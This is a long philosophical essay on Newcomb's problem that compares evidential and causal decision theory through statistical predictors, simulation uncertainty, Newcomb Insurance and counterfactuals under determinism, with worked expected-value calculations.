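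His next step is an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes a single forecast for everyone. She finds out what most people in the population would do. If the majority would take one box, she puts $1,000,000 in every opaque box, and otherwise she leaves them all empty. You know that 80% of people choose alike, but not which way, and you have no reason to think yourself unusual. If you start out thinking each possibility equally likely and then take one box, the probability that the majority does the same is

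(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The same calculation gives 0.8 if you take both. EDT therefore values one box at $800,000 and both at $201,000, just as it would with a predictor who was 80% accurate about you personally. But nobody has predicted what *you* will do, and Neal hopes this makes it easier to see that your choice doesn't affect what is in the box.

Here, all the opaque boxes within any one population have the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. Neal concludes that one-boxers can't defend their choice in this case by saying that they end up richer.

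An evidentialist can compare many towns and again point out that one-boxers are richer on average. Suppose that in half of the towns 80% of people take one box, and in the other half 80% take both. Overall, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, because most one-boxers live where the boxes are full. Within each town, though, two-boxers are richer. You don't know which kind of town you live in, so the evidentialist goes by the overall averages. The causalist replies that you already live in a particular town, and taking one box won't move you to another. The impersonal version makes this reply more vivid, but someone who rejected it in the original problem can still reject it here.

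Neal says that the prisoner's dilemma and the decision to vote in a large election are more like the impersonal problem than the standard one. He concludes that you should defect and not vote, as CDT recommends. He grants that the usual assumptions leave out most people's actual motives, such as concern for the other prisoner or a sense of duty, so he isn't advising people to skip real elections. His conclusion is also about human beings, not exact digital copies.

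### Finding out before you choose

The philosopher John Pollock offered another argument for taking both boxes. Suppose the predictor based its prediction on which of two variants of a gene you have, and a test could show which one you have and therefore whether the box is full. Pollock thought it uncontroversial that you should take both boxes after either result. If so, you should take both without the test, and you shouldn't pay $500 for it.

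Ahmed replies that you face different problems before and after the test, because your choice is evidence about the box only beforehand. Assuming that this makes no practical difference would mean assuming that EDT is wrong.

Neal thinks that this leaves the evidentialist paying for information she will ignore. Suppose the predictor is 80% accurate and that only people who would otherwise take one box ever want the test. Wanting it is then good evidence that your box is full. If you pay $500, take the test and then take both boxes, you should expect

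0.8 × $1,001,000 + 0.2 × $1,000 − $500 = $800,500

Taking one box without the test is worth $800,000. So the evidentialist pays $500 for a test result that can't affect what she does next, because once she knows it, she can take the extra $1,000 without regarding that as bad news. This is uncomfortable for EDT, but it depends on what wanting the test is evidence of. If wanting it is no evidence either way and the two variants are equally common, paying for the test is worth only $500,500, and she does better without it.

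Psychologists have found that people choose differently when they are uncertain. In 1992, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported an experiment in which 40 people played a series of prisoner's dilemmas on a computer. Some players defected when they knew the other player's choice, whether it was to cooperate or to defect, but cooperated when they didn't know it. The same participants then faced a Newcomb problem. The experimenters told them that a program from MIT had analysed their earlier choices and predicted what they would do next. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 or nothing. The experimenters also said that 92% of people who had chosen only Box B so far had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who had chosen both.

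Of the 40 participants, 65% chose Box B alone and 35% chose both. Shafir and Tversky attributed the choice of Box B alone to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people who don't know how something has turned out act as if they could still influence it. They believed that if you prefer an option whatever the facts turn out to be, you should also prefer it when you don't know them.

The experiment wasn't a very good test. Neal points out that the program didn't exist, that the prize was worth only about a dollar, and that people had little reason to think hard. Ahmed suggests that they may have thought the program was reading their initial inclinations, in which case EDT would also have told them to take both boxes. Neal sees little evidence for this. After the experiment, Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted about 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers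 from their earlier answers. They chose the rule to fit the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse on others, but it gives some support to the idea of a statistical predictor.

The results also don't show that the one-boxers were confused. Given the figures they heard, EDT values taking only Box B at 0.92 × 250 = 230 points and taking both boxes at 0.17 × 250 + 20 = 62.5. An evidentialist would also expect the pattern in the prisoner's dilemmas, since your move is no longer evidence about the other player's move once you know what the other player did. Few participants can have reasoned this way, but calling their choices magical thinking assumes that only the effects of a choice matter.

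### Who ends up rich?

One-boxers ask two-boxers, "Why ain'cha rich?" Ahmed and the philosopher Huw Price turned this question into an argument in 2012. They argued that you should take one box because one-boxing has a better average return than two-boxing, and everyone can see this in advance. Causalists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality.

With a realistic predictor, the picture is less tidy than either side suggests. Suppose that 1,000 people take one box, 1,000 take both, and the predictor is right about 60% of each:

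| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 600 leave with $1,000,000 | 400 leave with nothing |
| Two-boxers | 400 leave with $1,001,000 | 600 leave with $1,000 |

One-boxers still average $199,000 more. But the 400 richest people in the experiment all took both boxes, and the 400 poorest all took one.

The predictor in Neal's example rewards people for belonging to a group in which one-boxing is common. Everyone in the smaller group gets a full box, including the 45% who take both boxes, and none of them can earn it by their choice. The causalist's answer is therefore stronger against a statistical predictor than against a simulator, which responds to how you personally decide.

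The causalist can also appeal again to the friend who sees into the opaque box and would tell you to take both. Gallow uses such a friend to explain why taking one box seems attractive. In his example, you choose between two boxes, Lefty and Righty. Both hold $100 if an infallible predictor foresaw that you would take Lefty, and both hold $10 if the predictor foresaw that you would take Righty. EDT values Lefty at $100 and Righty at $10, so an evidentialist would pay up to $90 for the right to take Lefty. If she paid the full $90, a friend who could see $100 in each box would know she had wasted it, because she could have had the same $100 from Righty for free.

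According to Gallow, you confuse control over what you believe with control over what is true. As you lean towards Lefty, you become more confident that the boxes hold $100, and it feels as if you were putting the money there. Gallow tries to break this illusion by having you look at the choice as your better-informed friend would.

An evidentialist can reply as she did to Pollock. The friend has seen the money, so your choice gives her no new evidence about it, though it does give you some. The friend must also admit that one-boxers usually do well and two-boxers usually don't. Still, I-know-better arguments usually favour the person who knows more, and the evidentialist needs to explain why this one shouldn't. The friend is reporting what your act would bring about, and the evidentialist answers that you should care about more than that.

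Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, objects to the argument from wealth. He says that higher average returns in Newcomb's problem show little, because for almost any two decision theories, each does better than the other in some cases. He describes a case with several choices in a row in which followers of EDT predictably do worse than followers of CDT. A one-boxer who relies on average winnings therefore has to explain why the winnings in Newcomb's problem count for more than those in Weatherson's case.

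### Forecasts that people can defy

Newcomb's predictor seals her forecast in an opaque box, and her accuracy may depend on keeping it hidden. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) describes what she calls a counterpredictive device, a box with a red light and a green light. If you tell it which light it will flash, it flashes the other one. Anyone who can program could build one, and nothing about it is random.

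The device receives a forecast x, where 0 means red and 1 means green, and outputs 1 − x. An announced forecast is correct only if x = 1 − x, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies, so more information or a faster computer won't help. But the device is easy to predict if you keep your forecast to yourself. If someone else tells it "red", you can write "green" on a hidden card and be right every time.

Ismael argues that this is consistent with determinism, even though determinism seems to imply that a good enough predictor could work out what the device will do from the past and the laws. Her reason is that the announcement is one of the causes of the flash. To predict the flash, the predictor first has to predict her own announcement, and whenever she revises it, she changes what she is trying to predict. Ismael also argues that nobody inside the universe could collect all the information needed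 for a complete forecast. In relativistic physics, some of the influences that help to fix an event are, a moment before it, still too far away for any signal from them to have arrived.

People can behave like the device whenever they feel contrary. If the waiter says, "You'll have tea", you can order coffee to annoy him. So a reliable predictor of people has to hide her forecast or find one that stays true after she announces it. The waiter's forecast may stay true if the customer likes tea enough to order it anyway.

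Transparent boxes show when such a forecast exists. The chooser can now see what the predictor expected, and there are four ways to respond:

| How you respond to what you see | Which forecast would be correct? |
|---|---|
| Take one box, whether it is full or empty | "One box" |
| Take both boxes, whether it is full or empty | "Both boxes" |
| Take one if it is full, both if it is empty | Either |
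| Take both if it is full, one if it is empty | Neither |

The person in the last row is a counterpredictive device, meaning someone who does the opposite of whatever was predicted. Neal, following Viger and his colleagues, concludes that versions with two transparent boxes aren't entirely coherent, since no predictor could be right about everybody. Making both boxes transparent also removes the conflict between the theories, because EDT, applied act by act, then gives the same answer as CDT.

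Ismael finds an advantage in the same effect. If you ask a computer what answer it is about to display, whatever it displays will be true. She thinks your decisions are similar, because whatever you decide, you can't be wrong about what you have decided. This is why you can treat both options as open while you deliberate, even if someone in the next room has already written down the one you will choose.

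### Betting on the forecast

Ahmed has an argument against CDT that doesn't depend on envying rich one-boxers. In "Newcomb Insurance", the transparent box is empty. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast that you would take one box, and nothing otherwise. You choose one box or both. Then, before anyone opens the opaque box, you must bet on the forecast. If you bet that it was right, you win $25 or lose $75. If you bet that it was wrong, you win $75 or lose $25. The totals are in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, another of Schwarz's commentaries on Ahmed's book:

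| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet the forecast was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

The bet comes after the choice of boxes, so a causalist can use her choice as evidence like anyone else. Betting that the forecast was right has the higher expected value if she is more than 75% confident that it was. With a highly accurate predictor, she therefore makes that bet whichever boxes she took.

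In the first choice, the transparent box is empty, so taking it gains nothing and only the effect on the bet matters. If the causalist thinks the predictor forecast one box, taking one box gives her $125 and taking both gives her $25. If she thinks the predictor forecast both, taking both gives her $25 and taking one costs her $75. CDT therefore allows either choice, depending on what she expects.

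Either way, she ends up $50 worse off than she could have been. If she takes one box and bets that the forecast was right, she would have done $50 better in both columns by taking both boxes and betting that it was wrong. The same is true if she takes both and bets that it was right, compared with taking one and betting that it was wrong. She can work this out before she starts. She may still leave with $125, so the loss is relative to another available plan.

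Two-boxers say you should never choose an act if you know a particular alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed argues that any reason to accept this principle for single acts is also a reason to accept it for sequences of acts, and that CDT violates it for sequences. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed (2018) attributes this violation to the idea that, while choosing, you should ignore evidence that any observer would use. Someone following CDT disregards what their choice indicates about the forecast while making it, but bets on that same evidence a minute later.

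Schwarz replies that you control only your current choice. When you pick the boxes, you can't also make the later bet, and you already know how you will bet. You should treat your later self like another person. Two prisoners who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but that doesn't show that either chose badly, because neither could choose for both. Similarly, you can't choose the better plan in Newcomb Insurance at the first stage.

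This answer is consistent, but it makes CDT's advice depend on whether you make the two choices together or separately. If you made both at once, CDT would never settle on betting that a highly accurate forecast was right, because a different plan always pays $50 more. If you make them a minute apart, it recommends that bet, even though your aims haven't changed and you have learned nothing except what you chose. Schwarz accepts the difference because it reflects what you control at each moment. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow gives a similar warning about another sequence of choices, in which CDT seems to lead to long-run poverty, and argues that causalists should first get clearer about when one decision counts as part of a larger one.

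An evidentialist also takes one box and bets that the forecast was right, so she ends up with $50 less than if she had taken both boxes and bet against the forecast. But she never accepted the principle that you should reject an option that is sure to leave you worse off than another. Ahmed's argument is therefore aimed at people who take both of Newcomb's boxes because taking one is sure to leave them $1,000 worse off.

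Neal answers that no ordinary mechanism could produce Newcomb Insurance. The bet requires only 75% accuracy, and his own example of a statistical predictor reaches 77%. But the causalist's first choice depends on what she thinks the predictor expected, which depends on what she now expects to do. Neal says that this reasoning can end in something like a mental coin toss, and it is hard to see how anyone could predict the result from group statistics. He thinks that only a predictor who simulated her thoughts could make the case work, and that CDT would then give a sensible answer once the instability was resolved. This reply will satisfy people who, like Neal, trust their judgement only about cases they can picture in detail. Ahmed doesn't need a case like that, because a principle that is supposed to hold for every rational choice can fail in a case that nobody will ever face.

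## If the predictor simulates you, ask which one you are

Group statistics can make a predictor only so accurate. Neal argues that the more finely she measures your brain, down to the strength of single synapses, the less her records of other people help her, because none of them had a brain quite like yours. Your choice might depend on whether an old memory comes back to you, or whether your pencil breaks in the middle of a sum. He concludes that a predictor who is right 9,999 times in 10,000 must simulate your thoughts in detail, along with the room you will sit in, and fill the boxes according to what the simulated person does.

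Neal also assumes functionalism, the view that whether a system has a mind depends on how it works, not on what it is made of. On that view, the simulated person is conscious, and nothing in their experience reveals that they are a simulation. So in front of the boxes, you can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulation. If you are the simulation, the predictor hasn't filled the real box yet, and what you do now will cause her to fill it or leave it empty. The argument from causal dominance works only if your choice can't affect the contents, and you can't be sure of that.

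Carlsmith finds the idea in work by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2005) and by Andrew Critch (2017), though not necessarily in these terms. Neal published his own version in 2006, and he finds it strange that Lewis, who thought the best way to predict someone would be to use a replica, shows no awareness that you might be the replica.

The predictor needs you to be unsure whether you are the simulation. Suppose a sign in the simulated room says "You are the simulation", and a sign in the real room says "You are real". The simulated person takes one box, which causes the predictor to put in the million. The real person then takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000, so the forecast is wrong.

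You might think instead that a simulation could match your behaviour without having any experiences. You would then know that you aren't the simulation, because you have experiences. Neal would treat such a predictor like one who uses group statistics, and take both boxes.

### When both versions want the real one to be rich

Suppose that whichever version you are, you want the real person to get as much money as possible. The real person's winnings depend on what both versions do:

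| | The other version takes one box | The other version takes both |
|---|---|---|
| You are simulated and take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You are simulated and take both | $0 | $1,000 |
| You are real and take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You are real and take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If you are real, taking both boxes gains $1,000 in either column. If you are simulated, taking one box gains $1,000,000 in either column. Neither act is better in every row, so a causal decision theorist has to weigh the two possibilities.

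There is one simulation and one real person, and you have no evidence about which you are, so give each a probability of 0.5. Write p for your probability that the other version takes one box. Then:

U(one box) = 0.5 × [p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000] + 0.5 × [p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0] = $500,500 + p × $499,500

U(both boxes) = 0.5 × [p × $0 + (1 − p) × $1,000] + 0.5 × [p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000] = $1,000 + p × $499,500

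In each line, the first bracket covers the case where you are simulated and the second the case where you are real. Subtracting one line from the other cancels p and shows that taking one box is worth $499,500 more. For someone 99% confident that both versions take one box, Carlsmith calculates $995,005 for one box and $495,505 for two. The gap would be the same for someone who expected both versions to take two boxes, so an agent who starts with that expectation will abandon it.

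The odds that you're simulated don't have to be even. If x is the probability that you are, CDT recommends taking one box when x × $1,000,000 is more than (1 − x) × $1,000, which is true when x is above 1 in 1,001.

EDT also recommends one box, by a margin of $999,000 times the predictor's accuracy. With a near-perfect predictor, that is about twice the margin under CDT, because under CDT you count only what your own act causes, while under EDT you also count the good news that the other version has probably taken one box.

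### When each version cares only about itself

Now suppose that each version wants money for itself, and that the predictor shuts down the simulation as soon as it has chosen. If you are simulated, you get nothing whatever you do. The sums become:

U(one box) = 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × p × $1,000,000 = p × $500,000

U(both boxes) = 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × [p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000] = p × $500,000 + $500

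Taking both boxes is now better by $500, again regardless of p. Carlsmith's agent, who is 99% confident that both versions take both boxes, values taking one box at $5,000 and taking both at $5,500. EDT still recommends taking one box, so the conflict between the theories returns.

The two calculations differ only in the agent's aims. Even slight concern for the real person restores the first result, though. Suppose that if you are simulated, you value each dollar the real person gets at k dollars. Taking one box is better when 0.5 × k × $1,000,000 is more than 0.5 × $1,000, which is true when k is above 0.001. At that threshold, a simulated person would give up at most a tenth of a cent to get the real one a dollar.

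Neal doubts that a simulated person could coherently have no such concern, because their thoughts are nearly identical to the real person's and they are never sure that they aren't that person. He adds that who you are changes from minute to minute, so an egoist who didn't care about people who closely resemble them would have no reason to care about their own future self either.

This seems too quick. A selfish person can care about tomorrow's self because today's self will turn into it, but the simulation will stop without turning into the real participant. Carlsmith allows that a CDT agent who cares about the real person can take one box on these grounds, but he points out that decision theorists usually take an agent's aims as given and ask how to act on them. Under CDT, the selfish agent should still take both boxes.

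### Twins, genes and look-alikes

The exact copies in the prisoner's dilemma are selfish in this way too, and there is no simulation that either might be. You may not know which machine you are running on, but defecting gets that machine an extra $1,000 either way. Uncertainty would give you a reason to cooperate only if both copies cared about the same machine, say the one on Earth. Cooperating would then cost the Earth machine $1,000 if you were running on it and send it $1,000,000 if you weren't, which at even odds gives the familiar expected gain of $499,500. But nothing in the case gives both copies a reason to favour the same machine, and in Carlsmith's version they don't.

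Carlsmith adds that copies sometimes know which one they are, as the copies with different-coloured hats do. The authorities might have changed your copy's values, so that it wants paperclips while you want a flourishing society. He thinks you should still cooperate if your choices are closely enough correlated and you both gain enough from it.

Neal, who thinks human prisoners should defect, says that even if one prisoner is a fairly good simulation of the other, she is just as good a simulation of anyone else of the same type. Her choice therefore doesn't forecast what the other prisoner in particular will do.

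That reason doesn't apply to an exact digital copy, which is a forecast of only you. Neal sets artificial agents aside. A predictor could easily duplicate one and foresee its choice perfectly, but he doubts that the right decision for it must also be right for a human. We might first have to settle whether two computers running the same program in identical artificial rooms contain two conscious beings or one. If the answer is two, he asks whether a single computer that performs every operation twice, to catch hardware errors, also contains two. The even odds in the first calculation depend on counting versions, and nobody knows how to count them here.

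Carlsmith also questions whether accurate prediction requires a simulation that you might be. A predictor could use your genes, or observations of many people very like you, and Carlsmith would still want to take one box. Neal, who takes both boxes against such predictors, argues that they can't come close to perfect accuracy. He thinks the intuition for taking one box is strongest when the predictor is almost never wrong, but that such a predictor must be using a simulation, so CDT also recommends taking one box. In his view, people then wrongly extend the intuition to ordinary predictors.

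Carlsmith says this isn't what moves him. He says the trial runs with play money persuade him, and that he isn't wondering whether he is a simulation. But he concedes that the runs work much better with a very fine-grained predictor, who can anticipate even a player's whims. So the cases he finds most convincing are also the ones where a simulation is most likely, which gives Neal's diagnosis some support.

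### Several unreliable simulations

A perfect simulation of a human being is probably impossible, because quantum physics rules out copying a physical state exactly without disturbing the original. Neal thinks a copy good enough to be conscious is probably possible in principle, but that some people's simulations would quite often choose differently from them. A predictor might therefore run several simulations, with random variation in each, and predict the choice that most of them make.

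This changes CDT's advice. Suppose she runs three simulations, and you are certain that all the other versions of you take one box. If you are simulated, the other two simulations already form a majority, so your choice makes no difference. If you are real, taking both boxes gains you $1,000. So under CDT you should take both, which undermines your certainty that everyone takes one box.

Neal's solution is to randomise. Let each version take one box with probability p, using its own chance device. You are real with probability 1/4 and simulated with probability 3/4, and a simulated choice matters only if the other two simulations split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The advantage of one box over two is then

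−(1/4) × $1,000 + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000

This is zero when p is about 0.99983. At that value you have no reason to regret either result of the randomising, and if you considered a slightly higher or lower p, the sum would give you a reason to move back. The real person can expect $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than if every version always took one box. Neal thinks even this small gain refutes the idea that the real and simulated participants are one person who necessarily makes one choice, because such a person couldn't gain by having the versions differ.

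But when p is 0, by the formula, taking one box is worth $250 less than taking both. An agent who is sure that every version takes both boxes therefore has no causal reason to do anything else, and the real person leaves with $1,000. Doubt about which version you are makes the good outcome possible for a CDT agent, but doesn't guarantee it.

### Can beliefs about your place always rescue CDT?

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask how far the approach extends. The "ex ante optimal policy" is the one with the best expected result when you judge it in advance, counting everything your policy is evidence for. "Anthropics" here means reasoning about which of several possible observers you are.

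A predictor who is only 75% accurate could get that accuracy by tossing a coin. On heads she decides at random whether to fill the box, and on tails she simulates you and fills it only if the simulation takes one box. Philosophers disagree about a similar puzzle called Sleeping Beauty, in which someone wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and can't remember any earlier waking. Their two positions give different chances that you are the simulation. One side would say that facing the boxes tells you nothing about the coin, so your chance of being simulated is half of the 1/2 chance of tails, or 1/4. The other side counts the versions of you that you should expect to exist, and gets 1/3. If you care about the real person's money, CDT recommends taking one box on either view, by an expected $249,250 on the first and about $332,667 on the second.

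Cooper and colleagues use the second way of counting for their general results. They assume that the agent can randomise, and that each party randomises independently once its policy is fixed. They also assume that the agent has the same aims wherever she might be, so their results don't apply to a selfish simulation. A policy passes their test if an agent who expects to follow it has no causal reason to depart from it at the point where she finds herself.

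If the other parties' policies vary smoothly with yours, the policy that is best in advance always passes the test. This holds even when no simulation could reproduce the dependence exactly, because you can adopt beliefs that capture how a small change in your policy would shift theirs. If the dependence is merely continuous, so small changes in your policy never make theirs jump, a series of increasingly close simulation models gets as near to the best policy as you like.

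But worse policies can pass too. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories and chooses twice, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea can model each of Theodora's choices as made by three simulated Dorotheas, whose majority Theodora follows five times in six. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate about 88% of the time, which gives her about 2.19 units of utility. That policy passes, but so do always defecting, which gives her 2.08, and cooperating about 36% of the time, which gives her 1.68 and is the worst policy she could choose.

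The approach fails altogether when the dependence jumps, for example if a predictor fills the box for people certain to take one box but not for people who take it 99.9% of the time. Cooper and colleagues prove that for some problem with a jump, no reasonable beliefs about your place make the best policy pass. Beliefs are reasonable here if you give some probability to being any exact copy of yourself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise. They also show that the result can fail if the parties' random choices aren't independent.

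They extend their method to predictors who don't run simulations by suggesting that if a forecast is bound to match your act, perhaps you should treat it as a copy of you and think that you might be it. That is plausible for a detailed simulation, but much less so for a predictor who reads your DNA, since nothing in a gene test has your view of the boxes. A causalist could fairly object that the agent has adopted the belief because it leads to the right policy, not because she has evidence for it.

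When there really is a simulation, causes run forwards as usual. The simulated person chooses, and the predictor then fills the box. Cooper and colleagues observe that you can influence the physical choice or the forecast, depending on where you are, but never both. On the procedure account, however, one output determines both. An agent who takes one box because she might be the simulated person can, in Aaronson's words, quoted by Carlsmith, "still believe that the future doesn't affect the past". She has ordinary causal influence but doesn't know where she is exercising it. If she learned that she was the real participant, she would know that her choice couldn't affect the box, and under CDT she should again take both boxes.

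## Tell a prediction from an ordinary physical cause

If determinism is true, the world's past state is tied to your choice as tightly as a perfect simulation's forecast is. Suppose that yesterday's complete state, down to the position and velocity of every particle, and the laws of nature together determine that you will press the start button on your washing machine this afternoon. If you left the button alone and the same laws held, yesterday's state must have been different in some way, just as taking both boxes guarantees that an infallible predictor forecast both.

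Yesterday's weather was part of that state, but nobody treats it as a prediction of whether they will do the washing, or leaves the machine off so that yesterday will have been sunny. One reason is that the guarantee covers only the state as a whole, and two states can differ by a few molecules but have the same weather. A simpler reason, from CDT, is that when you compare acts, you should cut each one off from its causes and ignore what it implies about them.

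### Three ways to cut an act off from its causes

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed explains one method with the example of a washing machine, and the same example also works for the other two. Richard Nixon wants a clean shirt for tea and is deciding whether to press the machine's button. A wash takes an hour.

The first method is to intervene on a causal graph. Let R be whether it rained yesterday, N whether Nixon has run out of clean shirts, B whether he presses the button, and C whether his clothes are ready in time. If rain muddies his shirts, the graph corresponds to four equations:

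R := f(e₁)

N := g(R, e₂)

B := h(N, e₃)

C := k(B, e₄)

The sign := means that the right-hand side causes the value of the left-hand side. Each e stands for everything else that affects the variable. Sjölander (2026) explains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that to suppose Nixon presses the button, you delete the equation for B and replace B with "presses" in the other equations. Of those, only the equation for C contains B, so the supposition can change whether the clothes are ready but not whether it rained.

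Suppose it rains on half of all days, and Nixon does his washing after 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. Someone who knew only that he had pressed the button would think it 80% likely that it rained the day before. If you delete the equation for B, the probability of rain stays at 50%. Nixon presumably remembers the weather, so pressing the button gives him no further evidence about it, and EDT doesn't mislead him either. But deleting the equation would work even if he had forgotten.

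In a deterministic world, e₃ includes every detail of Nixon's brain that affects his choice. If he is going to leave the button alone, those details lead him to do so. The intervention makes him press it anyway without changing any of those details.

The second method uses a non-backtracking counterfactual. If Nixon presses the button, the closest world in which he presses it is the actual one. If he doesn't, the closest worlds in which he presses it match ours until just before the act, when a small miracle occurs, such as one extra neuron firing. After that, they follow the usual laws. "If Nixon pressed the button, his clothes would be ready" is true if his clothes are ready in all of the closest worlds. Yesterday's weather is the same in all of them as in ours.

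The third method leaves yesterday out and lists dependency hypotheses. Suppose a clean shirt is worth $10 to Nixon and the walk to the machine costs him $1 in effort:

| Dependency hypothesis | Probability | If he presses | If he doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine works | 0.90 | Clean shirt | No clean shirt |
| The machine is broken | 0.07 | No clean shirt | No clean shirt |
| A timer will start it anyway | 0.03 | Clean shirt | Clean shirt |

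U(press) = 0.93 × $10 − $1 = $8.30

U(don't press) = 0.03 × $10 = $0.30

None of the hypotheses includes what he will do, so he can use the same probabilities for both acts without contradicting himself.

On all three methods, Nixon should press the button, but they all face the same difficulty. According to *Decision-making under determinism*, you want to hold fixed everything outside your causal control, including the distant past and the laws. Under determinism, those two together entail your act, so you can't hold both fixed and vary the act. Supposing a small miracle keeps the past fixed but breaks a law. A dependency hypothesis avoids the problem only while it leaves out the full past or the laws. If it includes both, and you suppose the act they rule out, you have to assign a value to a contradictory outcome. This problem doesn't arise for Nixon, but it does for someone who bets on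 the past or the laws.

### Why a different past usually doesn't matter

Suppose we keep the laws of nature fixed and let the past vary instead. If Nixon had acted otherwise, the state of the world yesterday would have been different. But the difference could have been as small as a few molecules in slightly different places, with no visible effect until they affected his decision.

Nixon's act is evidence about yesterday's exact microscopic state, so EDT and CDT give the possible states different weights. But suppose that none of the states compatible with what he knows about the machine makes his afternoon better or worse than another. The value of each act then doesn't depend on which state was the real one, so the two theories give it the same value despite their different weights. The correlation between his act and the past therefore makes no difference to what he should do.

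This depends on several facts about ordinary life: the differences are microscopic, Nixon can't find out about them, nobody cares how the molecules were arranged, and nobody has read the arrangement and made something valuable depend on the result.

The next case changes only the last of these. Yesterday a scanner recorded Nixon's brain and surroundings, and a computer worked out whether he would press the button. The scanner's owner then put $1,000 in a tin behind the machine if the answer was yes, and left the tin empty if it was no. Every microscopic state that leads to pressing now comes with $1,000. Although the physics of his choice is the same as before, EDT now adds $1,000 to the value of pressing. CDT adds nothing, because the tin is already full or empty. The scanner and its owner have turned a difference of a few molecules into a difference of $1,000. A copy of you does something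 similar, because its choice is a large and visible effect of the state you both started from.

We can tell a prediction from an ordinary physical cause by asking two questions. Does the thing differ depending on which act you will do? And could someone read that difference, or could it affect something you care about? The weather normally fails the first test, since it was the same whether or not the molecules were going to lead Nixon to press the button. Yesterday's complete state passes the first test but fails the second. Lewis required so little of a prediction, not even that anyone form a belief, that the complete state comes close to qualifying.

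Both sides can use this comparison. A causalist can say that if you don't control yesterday's molecules, somebody looking at them doesn't give you control. A defender of acausal control can answer that you controlled them all along, and the scanner only gave you a reason to care. The comparison does show that the same laws of physics apply to Newcomb's problem and to doing the washing.

Weather also magnifies small differences, which complicates the argument. A few molecules out of place last year could have given us different weather this month. If most of the lawful histories in which Nixon doesn't press the button also had different weather yesterday, his choice would be evidence about yesterday's weather, which he might care about. To rule this out, we need a physical reason to expect the same visible past whichever way he decides.

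### Why not put the miracle after the act?

The laws of physics don't help by themselves, because the basic ones work as well backwards as forwards (with small qualifications). Lewis wanted to explain why the future depends on the present and the past doesn't, without simply declaring that the past is fixed. He ranked possible worlds by how close they are to ours, using two main rules. The most important is that a close world avoids big, widespread breaches of the actual laws. After that, a world is closer the larger the region of space and time in which it matches ours exactly.

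In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, Elga tests these rules by asking what would have happened if Gretta hadn't cracked an egg into a hot frying pan at 8:00. A world where she doesn't crack it and no law is broken would differ from ours at every moment, past and future. A world where a small miracle just before 8:00 makes a few extra neurons fire, so that she puts the egg back in the fridge, matches ours perfectly until the miracle. Under the rules, this second world is therefore closer to ours.

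Lewis thought that in a world where Gretta never cracked the egg, it would take a huge miracle at 8:05 to make everything match our world perfectly from then on. By 8:05 in our world, Gretta remembers cracking the egg, bits of it are stuck to the pan, and a neighbour may have filmed her. The miracle would have to produce all this evidence at once, and the evidence would be false.

Elga shows that a tiny miracle is enough. In reverse, the five minutes begin with the egg uncooking. Vibrations then converge on the middle of the pan, and sound waves close in from around the room and help to throw the egg back up into its shell. This works only if vast numbers of molecules move in exactly the right way. If a few molecules in the pan are shifted, the disturbance spreads to their neighbours, so the waves never form and the egg stays in the pan. Running the laws backwards from the actual state at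 8:05, with a few molecules shifted, therefore gives a past in which Gretta never cracked the egg. The memories and the film are still there, but they are false.

Lewis's rules therefore give us no reason to prefer the world with the early miracle. The reasoning that favors that world would also lead Nixon to the wrong choice. There might be a history in which a few molecules in his wet laundry are displaced, he never presses the button, and he has a clean shirt anyway. If that were the closest world, "I'd have had a clean shirt even if I hadn't pressed" would be true, and CDT would imply that he shouldn't press the button.

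*Fried Eggs, Thermodynamics, and the Special Sciences* (2011) defends Lewis by adding a rule that when we compare worlds, we should also count breaches of the laws of the special sciences, including the second law of thermodynamics. The second law says that the entropy of a closed system never decreases. Entropy roughly measures how many microscopic arrangements would look the same from outside. Elga's world breaches this law because a cooked egg that nobody cracked gathers heat and order in the pan until 8:05. A causalist could also stipulate that the past stays fixed, as many people who reject Lewis's rules do. CDT would then work as intended, but we still wouldn't know why this is the right way to compare acts.

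### The low-entropy past

The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer start from entropy instead. *Counterfactuals and the Past Hypothesis* (Frisch 2005) sets out and criticises their account. Suppose milk is half mixed into a cup of coffee. Most of the microscopic arrangements that look like this lead to a more thoroughly mixed cup, which is why milk mixes. But since the laws of physics also work backwards in time, the same counting implies that the milk was probably more mixed a minute ago, which is false. To block this conclusion for every moment in the past, Albert assumes that the universe began in a state of extremely low entropy, an assumption he calls the past hypothesis.

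Loewer argues that this gives visible history the shape of a tree that branches towards the future. Small changes to the present microscopic state can lead to very different visible futures, but they nearly all leave the visible past as it was. He uses this to work out what would follow from a decision. Let M be the visible state of the whole world when you decide, D the decision, and E some other event. "If I decided D, the probability of E would be p" is true when

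P(E | M, D) = p

with the past hypothesis assumed throughout. Loewer treats D as a tiny event in your brain that is compatible with M.

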